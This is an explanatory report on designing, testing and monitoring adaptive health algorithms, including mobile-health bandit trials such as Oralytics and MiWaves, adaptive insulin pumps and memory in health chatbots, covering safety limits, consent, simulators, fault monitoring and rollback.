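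A conservative bandit explores only as long as its total reward is almost certain to stay close to that of an existing policy, the baseline. Suppose a fixed schedule of prompts yields 70 seconds of brushing per session, and the designers will accept a loss of 5%. After 40 sessions, the baseline would have produced 2,800 seconds, so the algorithm's total must be almost certain to reach 2,660. Without any data on a new kind of prompt, a session with one might yield zero, so the algorithm can try it in only two of the first 40 sessions. Once it is clear from the data that the new prompt yields at least 60 seconds, the limit rises to 14.

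This rule applies to the total, not to each decision, so a dosing algorithm could satisfy it despite one dangerous overdose among many weeks of good results. A cap on the dose prevents such an overdose. A cap on the change per update gives people time to notice an error, but errors can still add up. If each weekly update can raise a dose by up to 10%, five wrong updates in a row can raise it by 61%. A later section describes how insulin systems use such caps.

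Human approval is impractical for 10,080 toothbrushing decisions, but a doctor can review a weekly change in a drug dose. But this review can distort what the algorithm learns. If doctors reject experimental doses mostly for patients who look worse at the bedside, the remaining data have the same confounding as ordinary hospital records. The system should store both the dose it proposed and the dose the patient got, so that analysts can still compare patients by the dose that was randomly proposed.

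Exploration should also stop in a crisis, for example when a user reports suicidal thoughts or a patient's blood pressure collapses. A fixed protocol then takes over. Developers have to define these triggers beforehand. They also have to mark the records collected under the protocol, because those records provide little evidence about the algorithm's own choices.

| Limit | Toothbrushing prompt | Drug dose |
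|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability for each action | Suitable | Only among doses a doctor would accept |
| Excluded actions | Few, such as prompts at night | Essential |
| Conservative bandit | Useful if an existing schedule already works | Useful, but not sufficient |
| Caps | A weekly maximum of prompts | Essential, on both the dose and its rate of change |
| Human approval | Of the update procedure, before launch | Of each update or unusual dose |
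| No exploration in a crisis | Rarely relevant | Essential |

### Research or care

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Oralytics and MiWaves ran as registered trials, so they clearly counted as research. It is less clear whether the definition applies when a health service adopts an updating app for routine use and the app keeps randomising.

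People who regard this as care point out that doctors often try one drug and then another without calling it research. Thompson sampling does something similar and moves people towards the better option as evidence builds up. A frozen policy also gives some people the wrong treatment, and can do so for years without producing the data that would reveal the mistake.

Critics reply that a doctor who switches a patient's drug expects that patient to benefit. In Oralytics, most of what the algorithm learned from one person's randomised sessions helped other people. This is clearest in a person's final session, because nothing the algorithm learns from it can help that person during the trial. The app still has at least a one-in-five chance of withholding a prompt in that session, even if prompts clearly work.

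Supporters can answer that this person has already benefited from 71 other people's randomised sessions, so the arrangement is mutual. That is a fair reply for a toothbrushing prompt, but people don't usually owe one another participation in an experiment, and they can't agree to an exchange they haven't been told about. The purpose of the randomisation is probably the best guide to whether it counts as care or research. It is close to care if designers would keep it even when only the present user mattered. But when they keep it so that researchers can analyse the data later, as with the limits of 0.2 and 0.8, it is research, whatever the app is called, and needs ethical review.

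### Consent when the algorithm will change

Consent forms normally describe a treatment, but nobody can say in week one how an updating app will treat someone in week eight. Some argue that this makes informed consent impossible, but the usual answer is that people can agree to the update procedure and its limits. A form for Oralytics could say that there is a 20% to 80% chance of a prompt before each usual brushing time, that this chance will change every week, and that other people's responses will affect it.

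Asking patients to consent once to a range of actions works when the limits are narrow and the actions harmless. Agreeing to "any dose up to the maximum" tells a patient very little, so patients using a dosing system should also be told the starting dose, the largest possible change in dose and who can stop the system. If patients had to consent to every nightly update, they would soon agree without reading. It makes more sense to ask again when the developers change the list of actions, the limits or the reward.

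The form should also state the reward in plain words. Someone who joins a study to cut down on cannabis may reasonably want to know that the algorithm is designed to increase engagement with the app. The form should also explain what happens to a participant's data if they leave. If the model is a small regression, developers can refit it without that person's records, but they can't undo the decisions those records have already influenced for other users.

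People need a real alternative if they refuse. In the Drink Less trial, anyone who withdrew consent got the standard app. An updating system could similarly offer a version that doesn't update. Asking permission does make trials smaller: Bell and colleagues report that 40% of users didn't consent, which is partly why the trial had 598 participants instead of the planned 2,000. If the people who refuse also respond differently, a model that learns only from those who agree may work poorly for them. Explaining the study more clearly is a better response to these problems than enrolling people without asking.

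### Early users and later ones

The first people to use an updating system get its least informed decisions, and later users benefit from the data this produces. Defenders of these systems reply that the first patients to receive any new treatment are in the same position. Freezing the model doesn't remove the problem, because earlier patients still supplied the training data, and later patients get worse decisions if the model goes out of date.

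The size of the burden matters more than its existence. The designers of Oralytics expected it to rely on its prior for about five weeks, until 15 participants had started. Trella and colleagues simulated ending this period once five had started. This changed average brushing by less than 0.2 seconds a session in all 12 versions of the simulation. The averages cover all participants, so the effect on the earliest ones could have been larger, but the stakes for them were low in any case.

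For a drug, designers can reduce the burden by starting everyone on standard treatment and testing only small changes to it. They can also offer early participants the improved version once it exists. That is fair compensation for a few badly timed prompts, but not for a serious bleed after an experimental dose of a blood thinner.

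## Testing, monitoring and fallback procedures

Developers can spare early users some of an algorithm's bad decisions by testing it on simulated people first. In the process Ghosh and colleagues describe, the team builds a simulator from earlier data, tries candidate algorithms in it under a range of conditions, and connects the best one to the rest of the software. The team then tests the whole system, first with artificial inputs and then with a small group of people.

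### Trying algorithms on simulated people

A simulator, or digital twin, is a set of statistical models that generate a person's next behaviour from their recent behaviour and the action they receive. The algorithm picks an action, the simulator returns a reward and a new state, and the algorithm learns from the result as it would in a real trial.

In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to prepare for ADAPT, a nine-month trial due to start in autumn 2026. An algorithm will decide twice a day, Monday to Saturday, whether to suggest activity to people in cardiac rehabilitation. The reward is a weekly questionnaire score for how they feel about being active, so 12 decisions share one reward. The team fitted the simulator to data from 28 people in an earlier trial that randomised its suggestions.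 They tested each candidate algorithm in 200 runs, each following 75 simulated people for 36 weeks.

Four of the five candidates did no better than sending a suggestion at random half the time. The team chose the fifth, which estimated how much each of the 12 decisions had contributed to the weekly score. Its advantage over random sending was small when suggestions had a small or medium effect, and clear only when they had a large one. Without the random comparison, the team would still have found the best candidate but would not have known that the other four were no better than chance.

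### What to vary in the simulator

A simulator fitted to one trial describes the people in that trial, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend varying the effect size, the differences between people, the amount of drift, and how much data is missing or late.

A simulator based on earlier data may show hardly any effect from the intervention. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed simulator of HeartSteps users in which activity suggestions lowered the weekly step count by an average of 0.02%. All algorithms would score about the same in such a simulator, so designers have to add larger effects that they consider plausible. They should also add negative effects, which the Oralytics simulations ruled out.

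Differences between people are harder to reproduce. Xu and colleagues calculated the ratio of the variation in walking patterns among simulated people to the variation among real people, which would ideally be 1. For the most recent HeartSteps trial, three simpler simulators had ratios between 0.03 and 0.12, depending on the measure. The detailed simulator reached about 0.3, so even its simulated people were far too alike.

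A simulator that understates how much people differ could hide harm. Suppose a prompt adds 12 seconds of brushing on average, and the gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. About 12% of people will then brush for less time after a prompt. If a simulator keeps only a tenth of that standard deviation, practically none of its simulated people will, and if it keeps three-tenths, about one in 30,000 will. The ratios that Xu and colleagues measured concern walking patterns, and responses to prompts might be easier or harder to reproduce. It is safer for designers to set the variation in responses themselves than to trust the fitted value.

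According to Xu and colleagues, a simple simulator that resamples old records is still good enough when new users resemble previous ones and the decision depends only on how active people are overall. It would be a poor guide to how much to pool data across users.

To test how the algorithm handles drift, designers can make the effect of prompts fade during a simulation, or change how the wristband counts steps halfway through. For missing data, they can delete records at random and in long stretches from the same people. The ADAPT simulator includes unanswered questionnaires but does not fully reproduce late data. Its developers also left out eight of the 43 people who had completed the earlier trial, because they had too little usable data. Conditions in the simulator are therefore probably easier for the algorithm than those it will face in real use.

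### Testing the software around the algorithm

Even a good algorithm can fail because of the software that feeds it data and delivers its decisions. Staff tests and pilots reveal many such faults. The Oralytics team tested its system on staff and then on nine participants for 35 days. MiWaves had two test rounds with five to ten people each.

Groups this small can't show what happens when many people use the system at once. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes a fault that appeared only as more participants joined Oralytics. The algorithm began to exceed a limit on data requests per minute and got empty replies. A test with a hundred artificial users would probably have exposed this before launch. Developers can also cause faults on purpose, for instance by switching off the database, sending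 malformed records or removing a participant halfway through.

### Recording decisions so that they can be replayed

For each decision, the system should store the code version, the current parameters, the state the algorithm received as input, the probability of each action, the action taken and the time. It should also store the random seed, a starting number that makes a computer's random draws repeatable. For each update, it should store the data used and the resulting parameters.

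Suppose the toothbrushing app's log records parameter version 12, a probability of 0.62, seed 417 and a sent prompt. An investigator who loads version 12 and enters the stored state should get 0.62 again. If the seed then produces a draw of 0.47, which is below 0.62, the app should have sent a prompt, as it did. If the log showed no prompt, the investigator would know that something had gone wrong after the calculation.

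Some HeartSteps decisions can't be reliably replayed from the stored data. *Did we personalize?* (2023) analyses a deployment with 91 users, in which the state included the person's steps over the previous 30 minutes. When step counts arrived late, the algorithm used estimates instead. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the system did not log these estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them. If the algorithm had used an estimate of 200 steps and the true number was 900, a replay would use 900 and could give a different probability. Storing the estimates and the real counts separately would have prevented this.

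Replay is also useful while a system is running. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams recalculated the parameters after each update and checked them against the logs. In LowSalt4Life 2, Gonzalez and colleagues compared each update made in the cloud with one they ran on their own computers. They also grouped decisions into bands 0.05 wide by the intended probability of a notification, and calculated how often the app sent one in each band. In three bands, the difference between this rate and the band's midpoint was statistically significant, which the team considered acceptable. With up to 20 bands, about one should differ by chance. Three is not alarming, but a fairer test would have compared each rate with the band's average intended probability, which may not be at the midpoint.

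The team also checked that updates ran on time and gave sensible output. Through these checks, they found a data-collection fault caused by software updates and fixed it within days.

### Red, yellow and green

Treating every fault as urgent will soon exhaust the people who run a monitoring system. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults into three levels of severity. The example checks in the table follow those used in Oralytics.

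| Severity | What the fault threatens | Example check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | People's experience, or the usefulness of the data | Has anyone had a prompt at all 14 decision points in the past week, or at none? | Alert the developers, fix the fault at once and confirm that the fix worked |
| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn or to choose actions | Did a request for someone's latest data fail or return a malformed record? | Use the fallback method, alert the developers and fix the fault after any red ones |
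| Green | Later analysis of the data | Does the record of a crash show who was affected and which fallback ran? | Complete the record and give it to the analysts |

A fallback method is a procedure fixed in advance that takes over when the algorithm or its data fail. It can turn a red fault into a yellow one, because people still get a reasonable action while developers make repairs. This doesn't work for every fault. If the database has failed to save something, there may be no obvious substitute. Some faults are also noticed late, since nobody can tell that a person has had too many prompts in a week until the week is nearly over.

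In both trials, the software emailed staff when it detected a fault. Oralytics staff also checked a dashboard every day. The Oralytics team had less than two months to build its monitoring system, so it used broad checks, such as a single alert for any failed communication with the central server. As a result, developers spent more time during the trial working out what each alert meant. The MiWaves team had longer to build its system, and its more specific checks made faults quicker to diagnose.

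### The Oralytics fallbacks

Oralytics had three fallbacks. If a phone could not get new instructions, the app used the last schedule it had saved. If the algorithm could not create a schedule, the system made each decision at random with a 50% chance of a prompt. If a record was malformed or unavailable, the system stored what it had but left that record out of the update.

The saved schedule worked because every morning the algorithm planned all its remaining decisions for a person's 70 days. It used the current state for that day's two decisions. For decisions in the next 13 days, it assumed recent brushing would stay the same and the person would not open the app. After that, it gave every prompt a 50% chance of being sent.

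The app fetched a new schedule only when the person opened it. If someone ignored the app for three weeks, their decisions were therefore personalised at first, then based on guesses, and finally made by coin flip. This was better than sending no prompts, but it gave the least personalised treatment to people who rarely opened the app.

A coin flip is a sensible fallback for deciding whether to send a prompt, because its probability is known and analysts can still compare sessions with and without a prompt. For drug doses, the fallback should be standard treatment, since a coin flip would be wholly unsuitable.

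### Failures that a frozen system would share

Many of the failures in these trials had little to do with learning. The Oralytics algorithm's service went down for two days in November 2023 and two days in January 2024. Trella and colleagues report that the outages affected 23 and 24 participants respectively. The apps used their saved schedules for up to 188 decisions, less than 2% of the trial's total. A frozen policy on the same server would have failed too, although developers could more easily have put it on the phone, where it wouldn't need the server.

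Early in the trial, staff noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the central server had not waited long enough for all the schedules and had sent some people blank ones. Developers fixed this on the next business day. The team lists the incident as green, apparently because the fault lay outside the algorithm. By the team's definition it seems to be red, since people were missing their prompts. Classifying faults by their effect on people, regardless of which component caused them, would avoid this confusion.

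An engineering fault also caused the system to save data from seven of the 79 participants incorrectly, making the data unusable. Losing data from 9% of participants would damage the evaluation of a frozen system just as much.

In MiWaves, the trial team removed some fraudulent participants on the first day without updating the algorithm's list of participants. As a result, one participant got the action intended for another, which would also have happened in a frozen system with the same list. Developers corrected the mismatch within a day.

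MiWaves also ran its algorithm and central server on one machine with shared memory, so both could crash when memory ran low. After two such incidents, the developers added memory and a red check to warn them before it ran out. The check later fired once. Ghosh and colleagues recommend reserving separate resources for each component so that one can't crash the other.

### Failures that updating makes worse

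One of the memory crashes happened during the daily update. Because the system had not marked the update as successful, it restarted with the previous rules and updated normally the next day. Without this precaution, a half-finished update could have left the algorithm with a mixture of old and new parameters. A frozen system does not have this risk because its model is not updated after deployment.

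Bad data can do more lasting damage when a model keeps updating. In the MiWaves time-of-day bug, one empty reply from the central server could affect all of a participant's later decisions. A frozen system with this bug would choose actions for the wrong time of day until someone repaired it. An updating system could also learn from morning data labelled as evening, and keep using what it had learned after the repair.

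Suppose people brush for 60 seconds without a prompt and 72 seconds with one. In week three, a software fault records every session with a prompt as zero. That week's data show prompts reducing brushing by 60 seconds, although they really add 12. Developers repair the fault at the end of the week but leave the false records in the data. If the algorithm gives every week equal weight, its estimate of the effect changes as follows:

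| After week | Estimated effect of a prompt |
|---|---|
| 2 | +12 seconds |
| 3 | −12 seconds |
| 4 | −6 seconds |
| 5 | −2.4 seconds |
| 6 | 0 seconds |
| 7 | +1.7 seconds |
| 10 | +4.8 seconds |

The estimate does not become positive again until week seven, four weeks after the repair. Recovery could take longer in practice, because the algorithm would send fewer prompts in the meantime and so collect less evidence that they work. With full pooling, everyone would get fewer prompts, including people whose records were correct. A frozen system might also treat people as poor brushers for a week or so after the repair, until the zeros dropped out of their recent averages. But its estimate of the prompt's effect would stay at 12 seconds.

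### What silence from a check means

Trella and colleagues report that the red checks for unreasonable numbers of prompts and out-of-range probabilities never fired in Oralytics or MiWaves. This is reassuring only if the checks would have detected these problems had they occurred.

MiWaves was supposed to flag anyone who got a message at more than 80% of the past week's decision points, or at fewer than 20%. With 14 decision points a week, that means at least 12 messages or at most two. If the probability of a message were always 0.5, each participant would have a 1.3% chance of being flagged in any given week, and about six flags would be expected by chance among the 122 participants over four weeks.

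The lack of alarms is therefore surprising. The software may have applied a different rule from the one the team described, or the check may not have worked. Developers can find out by adding a fictitious participant with 14 messages in a week and seeing whether an alert arrives. This test is worth running for every red check before launch and again during the trial.

### When to pause, roll back or freeze

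If new data look suspicious but the current parameters are sound, the team should pause updates and keep using those parameters. A short pause usually does little harm. In the earlier example, where a prompt's effect fades by 0.3 seconds a day, two weeks without an update add about 4 seconds of error.

If bad data have already changed the parameters, the team needs to roll back to the last good version. In the example of the false zeros, the team would restore the parameters from week two and remove the false records, or the next update would bring the error back. The team should then rerun the later updates with correct data and record which decisions came from the faulty version.

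Some rollbacks can be automatic. An ADAPT update has several parts, including an estimate of how each person currently feels about activity and a new estimate of the value of each action. Liu and colleagues plan to check these parts and keep the last validated version of any that fail. This preserves more new information than rejecting the whole update. But it can combine parts from different weeks, so the team should test such combinations in the simulator.

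Validity checks mostly catch impossible values, so they could miss an estimated effect of −12 seconds, which is possible. A limit on how far an estimate may move in one update would have caught the jump from +12 to −12. A real change in people's behaviour could also exceed that limit, so the best response is to pause and investigate before deciding whether to roll back.

Freezing the system for the rest of a trial makes sense if faults keep recurring and nobody can explain them. The team should freeze the last version that passed its checks, which may not be the latest. But if prompts are harming people, freezing the system will continue the harm, so the team has to stop the prompts. The trial protocol should set out these rules in advance, because decisions made under pressure are hard to justify or reproduce.

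### Slow harm to a small group

Trella and colleagues define a yellow fault as a technical failure, such as a malformed record. They deliberately exclude problems like drift and poor starting values, so an algorithm can pass every check for yellow faults and still learn the wrong thing.

In the earlier example of 72 people, the shared model sent everyone prompts about 80% of the time, although prompts shortened brushing by 8 seconds for 12 people. The prompt probabilities were within the limits, the records were complete and a replay gave the same decisions. Average brushing time rose, so the dashboard did not reveal that those 12 people were brushing for less time when prompted.

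To find the harm, the team has to compare sessions with and without a prompt among the 12 people affected. With noise of 62 seconds per session, the standard error after four weeks is about 6 seconds, so a loss of 8 seconds could easily be chance. After all 70 days the standard error is still 3.8 seconds, and the loss is barely distinguishable from zero. This also assumes that the team knows which 12 people to look at. If it checks 20 possible groups, about one will look unusual by chance.

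Monitoring during a trial can't solve this problem when groups are small. The team can choose a few groups in advance, such as night-shift workers, and review their data at fixed times, with a lower threshold for concern than for proof of harm. It can also ask participants whether the prompts bother them and make the prompts easy to turn off. Someone who finds prompts distracting may know this weeks before the team can see it in the data.

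## Insulin systems that adjust to each patient

Oralytics pooled its users' data because 140 noisy brushing sessions reveal little about one person. A glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, which is enough for an insulin pump to learn from its own user's data alone. Mistakes are also much more dangerous. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to replace it for life. Too much can cause hypoglycaemia within hours, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Regulators have nevertheless authorised several devices that keep re-estimating a patient's insulin needs and act on the new estimates without a doctor approving each change.

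### A fast loop and a slow loop

An automated insulin delivery system consists of a sensor, a pump and a control algorithm. Its fast loop is feedback control, as in a thermostat, and commonly runs every five minutes. Most algorithms predict glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, and raise or lower the insulin to bring glucose towards a target.

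The slow loop learns online from one patient's data, with no pooling across patients, and changes the numbers that the fast loop uses. Suppose someone's glucose climbs to 200 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) every night. The fast loop adds insulin each time, but only once it detects or predicts the rise. After several nights, the slow loop raises its estimate of the person's insulin needs, and the fast loop starts from a larger dose.

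Some systems rely almost entirely on the fast loop. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* explains that Tandem's Control-IQ works from background rates and correction factors programmed in advance. In *Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery*, Kovatchev, Colmegna and colleagues (2025) write that most automated insulin delivery algorithms do not adapt to their users' changing physiology.

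### What four systems adjust

Pumps deliver background (basal) insulin in small amounts all day, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or high readings. The table compares the slow loops and dose limits of three systems. The iLet Bionic Pancreas details come from an FDA clearance summary (2023), and the Omnipod 5 details come from its maker's page for clinicians (Omnipod). The MiniMed 780G details come from AGDT's *MiniMed™ 780G with SmartGuard™ function* (2022), a fact sheet by a working group of the German Diabetes Society, and from *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*.

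| System | What the slow loop re-estimates | How often | Main limits on automatic doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLet | Background, correction and meal insulin | Continually | 11.5 units an hour of background insulin, 3 units per sensor-based correction, 24 units per announced meal |
| Omnipod 5 | The "Adaptive Rate", about half of recent daily insulin | At each change of Pod, the disposable pump | Four times the Adaptive Rate, and less during the first Pod |
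| MiniMed 780G | Total daily insulin and sensitivity to insulin | Every 24 hours | Background insulin up to 150% above its base rate, corrections up to 8% of daily insulin in 45 minutes |

CamAPS FX, which the FDA cleared in May 2024 (FDA, 2024), re-estimates a patient's sensitivity to insulin, how much of a meal's carbohydrate reaches the blood, and how long a dose keeps working. It varies the background insulin rate widely rather than giving automatic correction boluses, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*.

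The systems also differ in what they need at the start. The iLet begins with only the user's body weight. Omnipod 5 makes its first estimate from the background rates that the user enters during setup and ignores later changes to those rates. According to MiniMed's *SmartGuard technology*, the 780G collects data for 48 hours before its automatic mode, SmartGuard, can begin.

Accounts of the 780G's slow loop differ on how many days of past data it uses. AGDT gives a window of two to six days, but *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings* gives five to seven. The window's length affects how quickly the pump responds to a change and how long a few unusual days influence its doses.

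The slow loop also does not adjust some important settings. On the 780G, the user or clinician still sets the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio for meals, which AGDT describes as the adjustable setting with the biggest effect on glucose. A patient with a poor ratio could therefore have high readings after every meal, even if the pump estimates daily insulin needs well.

### An illness that looks like a lasting change

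The following example is illustrative and does not describe any product's rule. A pump estimates that its user needs 40 units of insulin a day. Each night it moves the estimate 30% of the way towards the amount the person used that day. An infection then raises use to 60 units for three days:

40 + 0.3 × (60 − 40) = 46

46 + 0.3 × (60 − 46) = 50.2

50.2 + 0.3 × (60 − 50.2) ≈ 53.1

On the fourth day the patient has recovered and needs 40 units again, but the estimate is a third too high. If insulin use returns to 40 units immediately, the estimate takes six more nights to come within 2 units of that. It could take longer, because an estimate that is too high can lead the pump to give more insulin, which then counts as use.

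The error matters most when the pump calculates a correction. A common rule of thumb divides 1,500 by a person's daily insulin to estimate how far one unit lowers glucose. This gives 37.5 mg/dL at 40 units a day, which is correct for this patient, but about 28 mg/dL at the inflated estimate of 53.1 units. To bring a reading of 250 mg/dL down to 110, the pump should give 3.7 units, but with the inflated estimate it gives 5. Unless the fast loop cuts background insulin in time, glucose falls to about 64, below the usual threshold of 70 for hypoglycaemia.

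A cap of 5% per update reduces the danger. The estimate then rises to only 42, 44.1 and 46.3 during the illness, and the same correction would bring glucose down to about 88. But the cap delays the response to a lasting change, such as one caused by long-term steroid treatment. If the patient's needs have risen to 60 units, the uncapped estimate comes within 5% of that figure after six updates and the capped one after nine. Until then, the fast loop has to supply the difference, usually after glucose has risen.

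The best cap therefore depends on how much the fast loop can compensate. The slow loop can be cautious if the pump can quickly multiply its background insulin rate. A system that only recommends doses once a week can't correct its estimate between recommendations, so both errors last longer.

### What the trials compared

The iLet's pivotal trial randomly assigned 440 adults and children with type 1 diabetes at 16 US centres either to use the iLet or to continue their usual injections or pump with a continuous glucose sensor for 13 weeks. The main outcome was HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. HbA1c ended 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet than with usual care, according to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report. Among adults, 43% of those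 using the iLet with standard rapid-acting insulin lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.5 percentage points, compared with 17% of those in usual care.

The meta-analysis *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* found minimal increases in hypoglycaemia and other adverse events. It counts four randomised studies, but these are probably separate reports of the same 13-week trial, so it adds little independent evidence. The FDA's summary reports two cases of ketoacidosis in the iLet group, both related to failures of the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin under the skin.

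This comparison with usual care does not isolate the benefit of adaptation. Only 31% of participants already used an automated system, so most people who switched to the iLet gained a fast loop and a slow loop together. The slow loop might account for most of the half-point difference or hardly any of it. To find out, investigators would have to compare the iLet with a version whose slow loop is frozen after the first few weeks.

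Pivotal studies of the other pumps are even less informative on this point. The SmartGuard study summarised by the FDA (2025) had no comparison group. HbA1c fell from 7.4% to 6.7% in adults and from 7.7% to 7.3% in children, with no severe hypoglycaemia reported in the children. But SmartGuard was off for most participants during the baseline period, so the improvement again reflects the combined effect of both loops. A 2025 study of Omnipod 5 in 305 adults with type 2 diabetes also compared people with their own earlier results. Time above 180 mg/dL fell from 54% to 34%, while time below 70 mg/dL stayed at 0.2%.

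A trial of insulin injections comes closer to isolating the effect of adaptation. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) gave 84 adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes the same dose-calculating app for 12 weeks. For half of them, an algorithm also re-estimated the background and meal doses every week. It fitted a model to the past week's data, then recommended doses between the old ones and the model's estimates, moving closer to the estimates when the model explained the data well.

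HbA1c fell by 0.40 points more with weekly updates (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). The algorithm raised both background and meal doses for 12 people, lowered both for 11, and raised one and lowered the other for the remaining 19. The average change in dose did not differ between the groups, so a single pooled adjustment would have missed most of the dose changes these patients needed.

The 0.40-point fall should be interpreted with caution. A fall of that size normally goes with average glucose about 11 mg/dL lower, but the sensors showed no difference in time spent in, above or below the target range. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial was too small to detect a difference and that the sensors were inaccurate. Participants also knew which version they had, and the comparison group's doses were not fixed, because patients and their doctors made 65 changes to the settings.

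Earlier trials of similar systems were less encouraging. Kobayati and colleagues cite three trials in people using injections, and none improved glucose control. However, *Utility and precision evidence of technology* describes a six-month trial in 122 pump users where automated advice was no worse than intensive adjustment by physicians. Automated advice of that standard would be useful where patients wait months for an appointment.

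The d-Nav system is a handheld device that recommends the dose for each insulin injection in type 2 diabetes, as part of a clinician-run service, according to *Insulin therapy for type 2 diabetes*. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Education and Management* cites a multicentre randomised trial by Bergenstal and colleagues, published in 2019, in which 181 people had support from clinicians for six months and about half also used d-Nav. HbA1c fell by 1.0 point with the device and 0.3 without it. Because clinicians could adjust doses in both groups, the trial is good evidence for frequent automated adjustment over occasional human adjustment. It does not show how either compares with leaving doses unchanged.

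Kovatchev and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a different kind of adaptation, in which patients used a digital twin of their own glucose control to see how different choices might have worked out. Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 72% to 77%, and HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.6%, according to UVA School of Medicine's *CDT researchers find the future of diabetes management isn't automation* (2026). Both the settings and the patients' decisions could change, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

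### Why regulators accept this updating

The maker fixes the update rule before the device reaches patients, so it can test the rule in advance on simulated patients and in trials. The FDA cleared both the iLet and SmartGuard as substantially equivalent to Control-IQ, even though the iLet learns most of the settings that Control-IQ's users must program. The change control plan in SmartGuard's 2026 clearance focuses on connections to other sensors and pumps, according to Innolitics' *SmartGuard Technology; Predictive Low Glucose Technology*, while adjustment to the individual was already part of the cleared device.

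The slow loop also controls only a few numbers, and most of them have a plain medical meaning. A clinician who sees an estimated need of 90 units a day for a patient who has always used 40 will know something is wrong. A bad estimate also usually shows up in the glucose readings within hours, whereas the developers of the vasopressin rule had no comparable check.

Hard limits restrict how much harm the remaining errors can do. The iLet's ceiling of 24 units for a meal is the same for everyone, so it offers little protection to a small child who needs 10 units in a whole day. A limit based on the person's own needs protects that child better, but it rises if the system overestimates those needs. In the illness example, 8% of daily insulin is 3.2 units before the infection and 4.3 after it. Using both kinds of limit gives some protection against each problem.

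The 780G also switches to a restricted rate, called Safe Basal, after seven hours at maximum background delivery, and to manual mode four hours later. US rules require this class of device to keep therapy safe when it loses contact with other devices, to continue operating safely when incoming data are out of bounds, and to log its commands and malfunctions.

Kobayati and colleagues added a requirement that a clinician review and approve any dose that had moved more than 30% from its starting value or from the last approved one. Clinicians reviewed 50 such changes in 12 weeks and approved all of them without modification. The changes may all have been sound, or the reviewers may have come to trust the algorithm too readily. Adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to a test version would help distinguish these explanations.

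### Where the slow loop can go wrong

A system that estimates a patient's needs from insulin use can set them too low when the patient misses meal doses. Omnipod 5 assumes that background insulin makes up about half of the daily total. Its maker describes a fictional patient, John, who needs 50 units a day. This gives him an Adaptive Rate of 25 units a day and a delivery ceiling of about 4.2 units an hour. If John skips meal doses worth 15 units and the pump makes up only 5 of them, his recorded total falls to 40 units and his ceiling to 3.3 units an hour, although his needs haven't changed. The pump can then deliver less insulin per hour to correct the high glucose that follows his next missed dose.

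Some users also enter false information on purpose. A person who wants a larger dose from the 780G can report carbohydrate they haven't eaten, a workaround the manufacturer does not recommend. AGDT notes that the pump stores mealtime information for later bolus adjustments, so a false meal might affect future doses.

Patients have built systems meant to work without meal announcements. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes open-source algorithms that respond to an unexpected rise in glucose with frequent small boluses while cutting background insulin. This speeds up the fast loop, but the insulin still starts after the meal. Current systems are also less reliable when meals, exercise, illness and stress overlap, according to *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*.

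A blocked infusion set can look like an illness because glucose rises and the pump commands more insulin. Little of that insulin reaches the body, but if the slow loop counts it as used, its estimate of the patient's insulin need rises. Once the patient replaces the set, insulin works normally again, but the doses are now based on an estimate that is too high. The 780G's time limit on maximum delivery should catch a complete blockage, though it might miss a partial one.

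Random sensor errors mostly average out over several days, but a consistent error does not. A sensor that always reads 20 mg/dL too low will lead a pump with a target of 110 to hold true glucose near 130. The slow loop will then treat the smaller amount of insulin as the person's normal need. Eight of Kobayati's participants shared data from a second sensor worn alongside the study's. The study sensor gave more low readings and fewer high ones than the other type, so an algorithm could learn different doses for the same person depending on the sensor.

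An error in the slow loop is most dangerous when the fast loop has no readings. If the iLet's sensor stops working, the pump keeps delivering background insulin based on past requirements and relies on the user to enter fingerstick measurements. The FDA's summary advises keeping such periods as short as possible. If a pump with the illustrative update rule lost its sensor on the morning after the infection, it would set background insulin from an estimate a third too high, and nothing would reduce the dose until the patient checked their glucose.

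## Health chatbots with fixed weights and changing memory

A health chatbot built on a language model has billions of weights, whereas an insulin pump's slow loop revises a few numbers that a clinician can check quickly. The chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but the chatbot can still change after release in three ways. The software around the model can store notes about a person and add them to later messages. The developer can replace the model, or the standing instructions it gets with every conversation, for all users at once. The developer can also use people's ratings or conversations to train the next version.

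### How stored notes imitate learning

Suppose the woman with the walking app asks a chatbot when she should walk, and it suggests half past twelve. She replies that she has meetings then, and the software stores the note "busy at midday". In week five she asks the same question. The software adds the note to her message, and the model now suggests six o'clock. The model's weights have not changed, and if she deletes the note she will probably get the midday suggestion again.

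Her updating app reached a similar result only after four weeks of ignored suggestions, while the chatbot changed after one sentence. But the app would gradually correct itself if her meetings stopped, whereas the chatbot's note stays until someone removes it or the software replaces it.

Memory software usually extracts short statements from a conversation, later retrieves those that seem relevant, and inserts them into the model's input. Each step can lose information. Suppose the woman also says that daily walks mean she can skip her blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot corrects her. If the software extracts only what she said, it will store her mistake without the correction.

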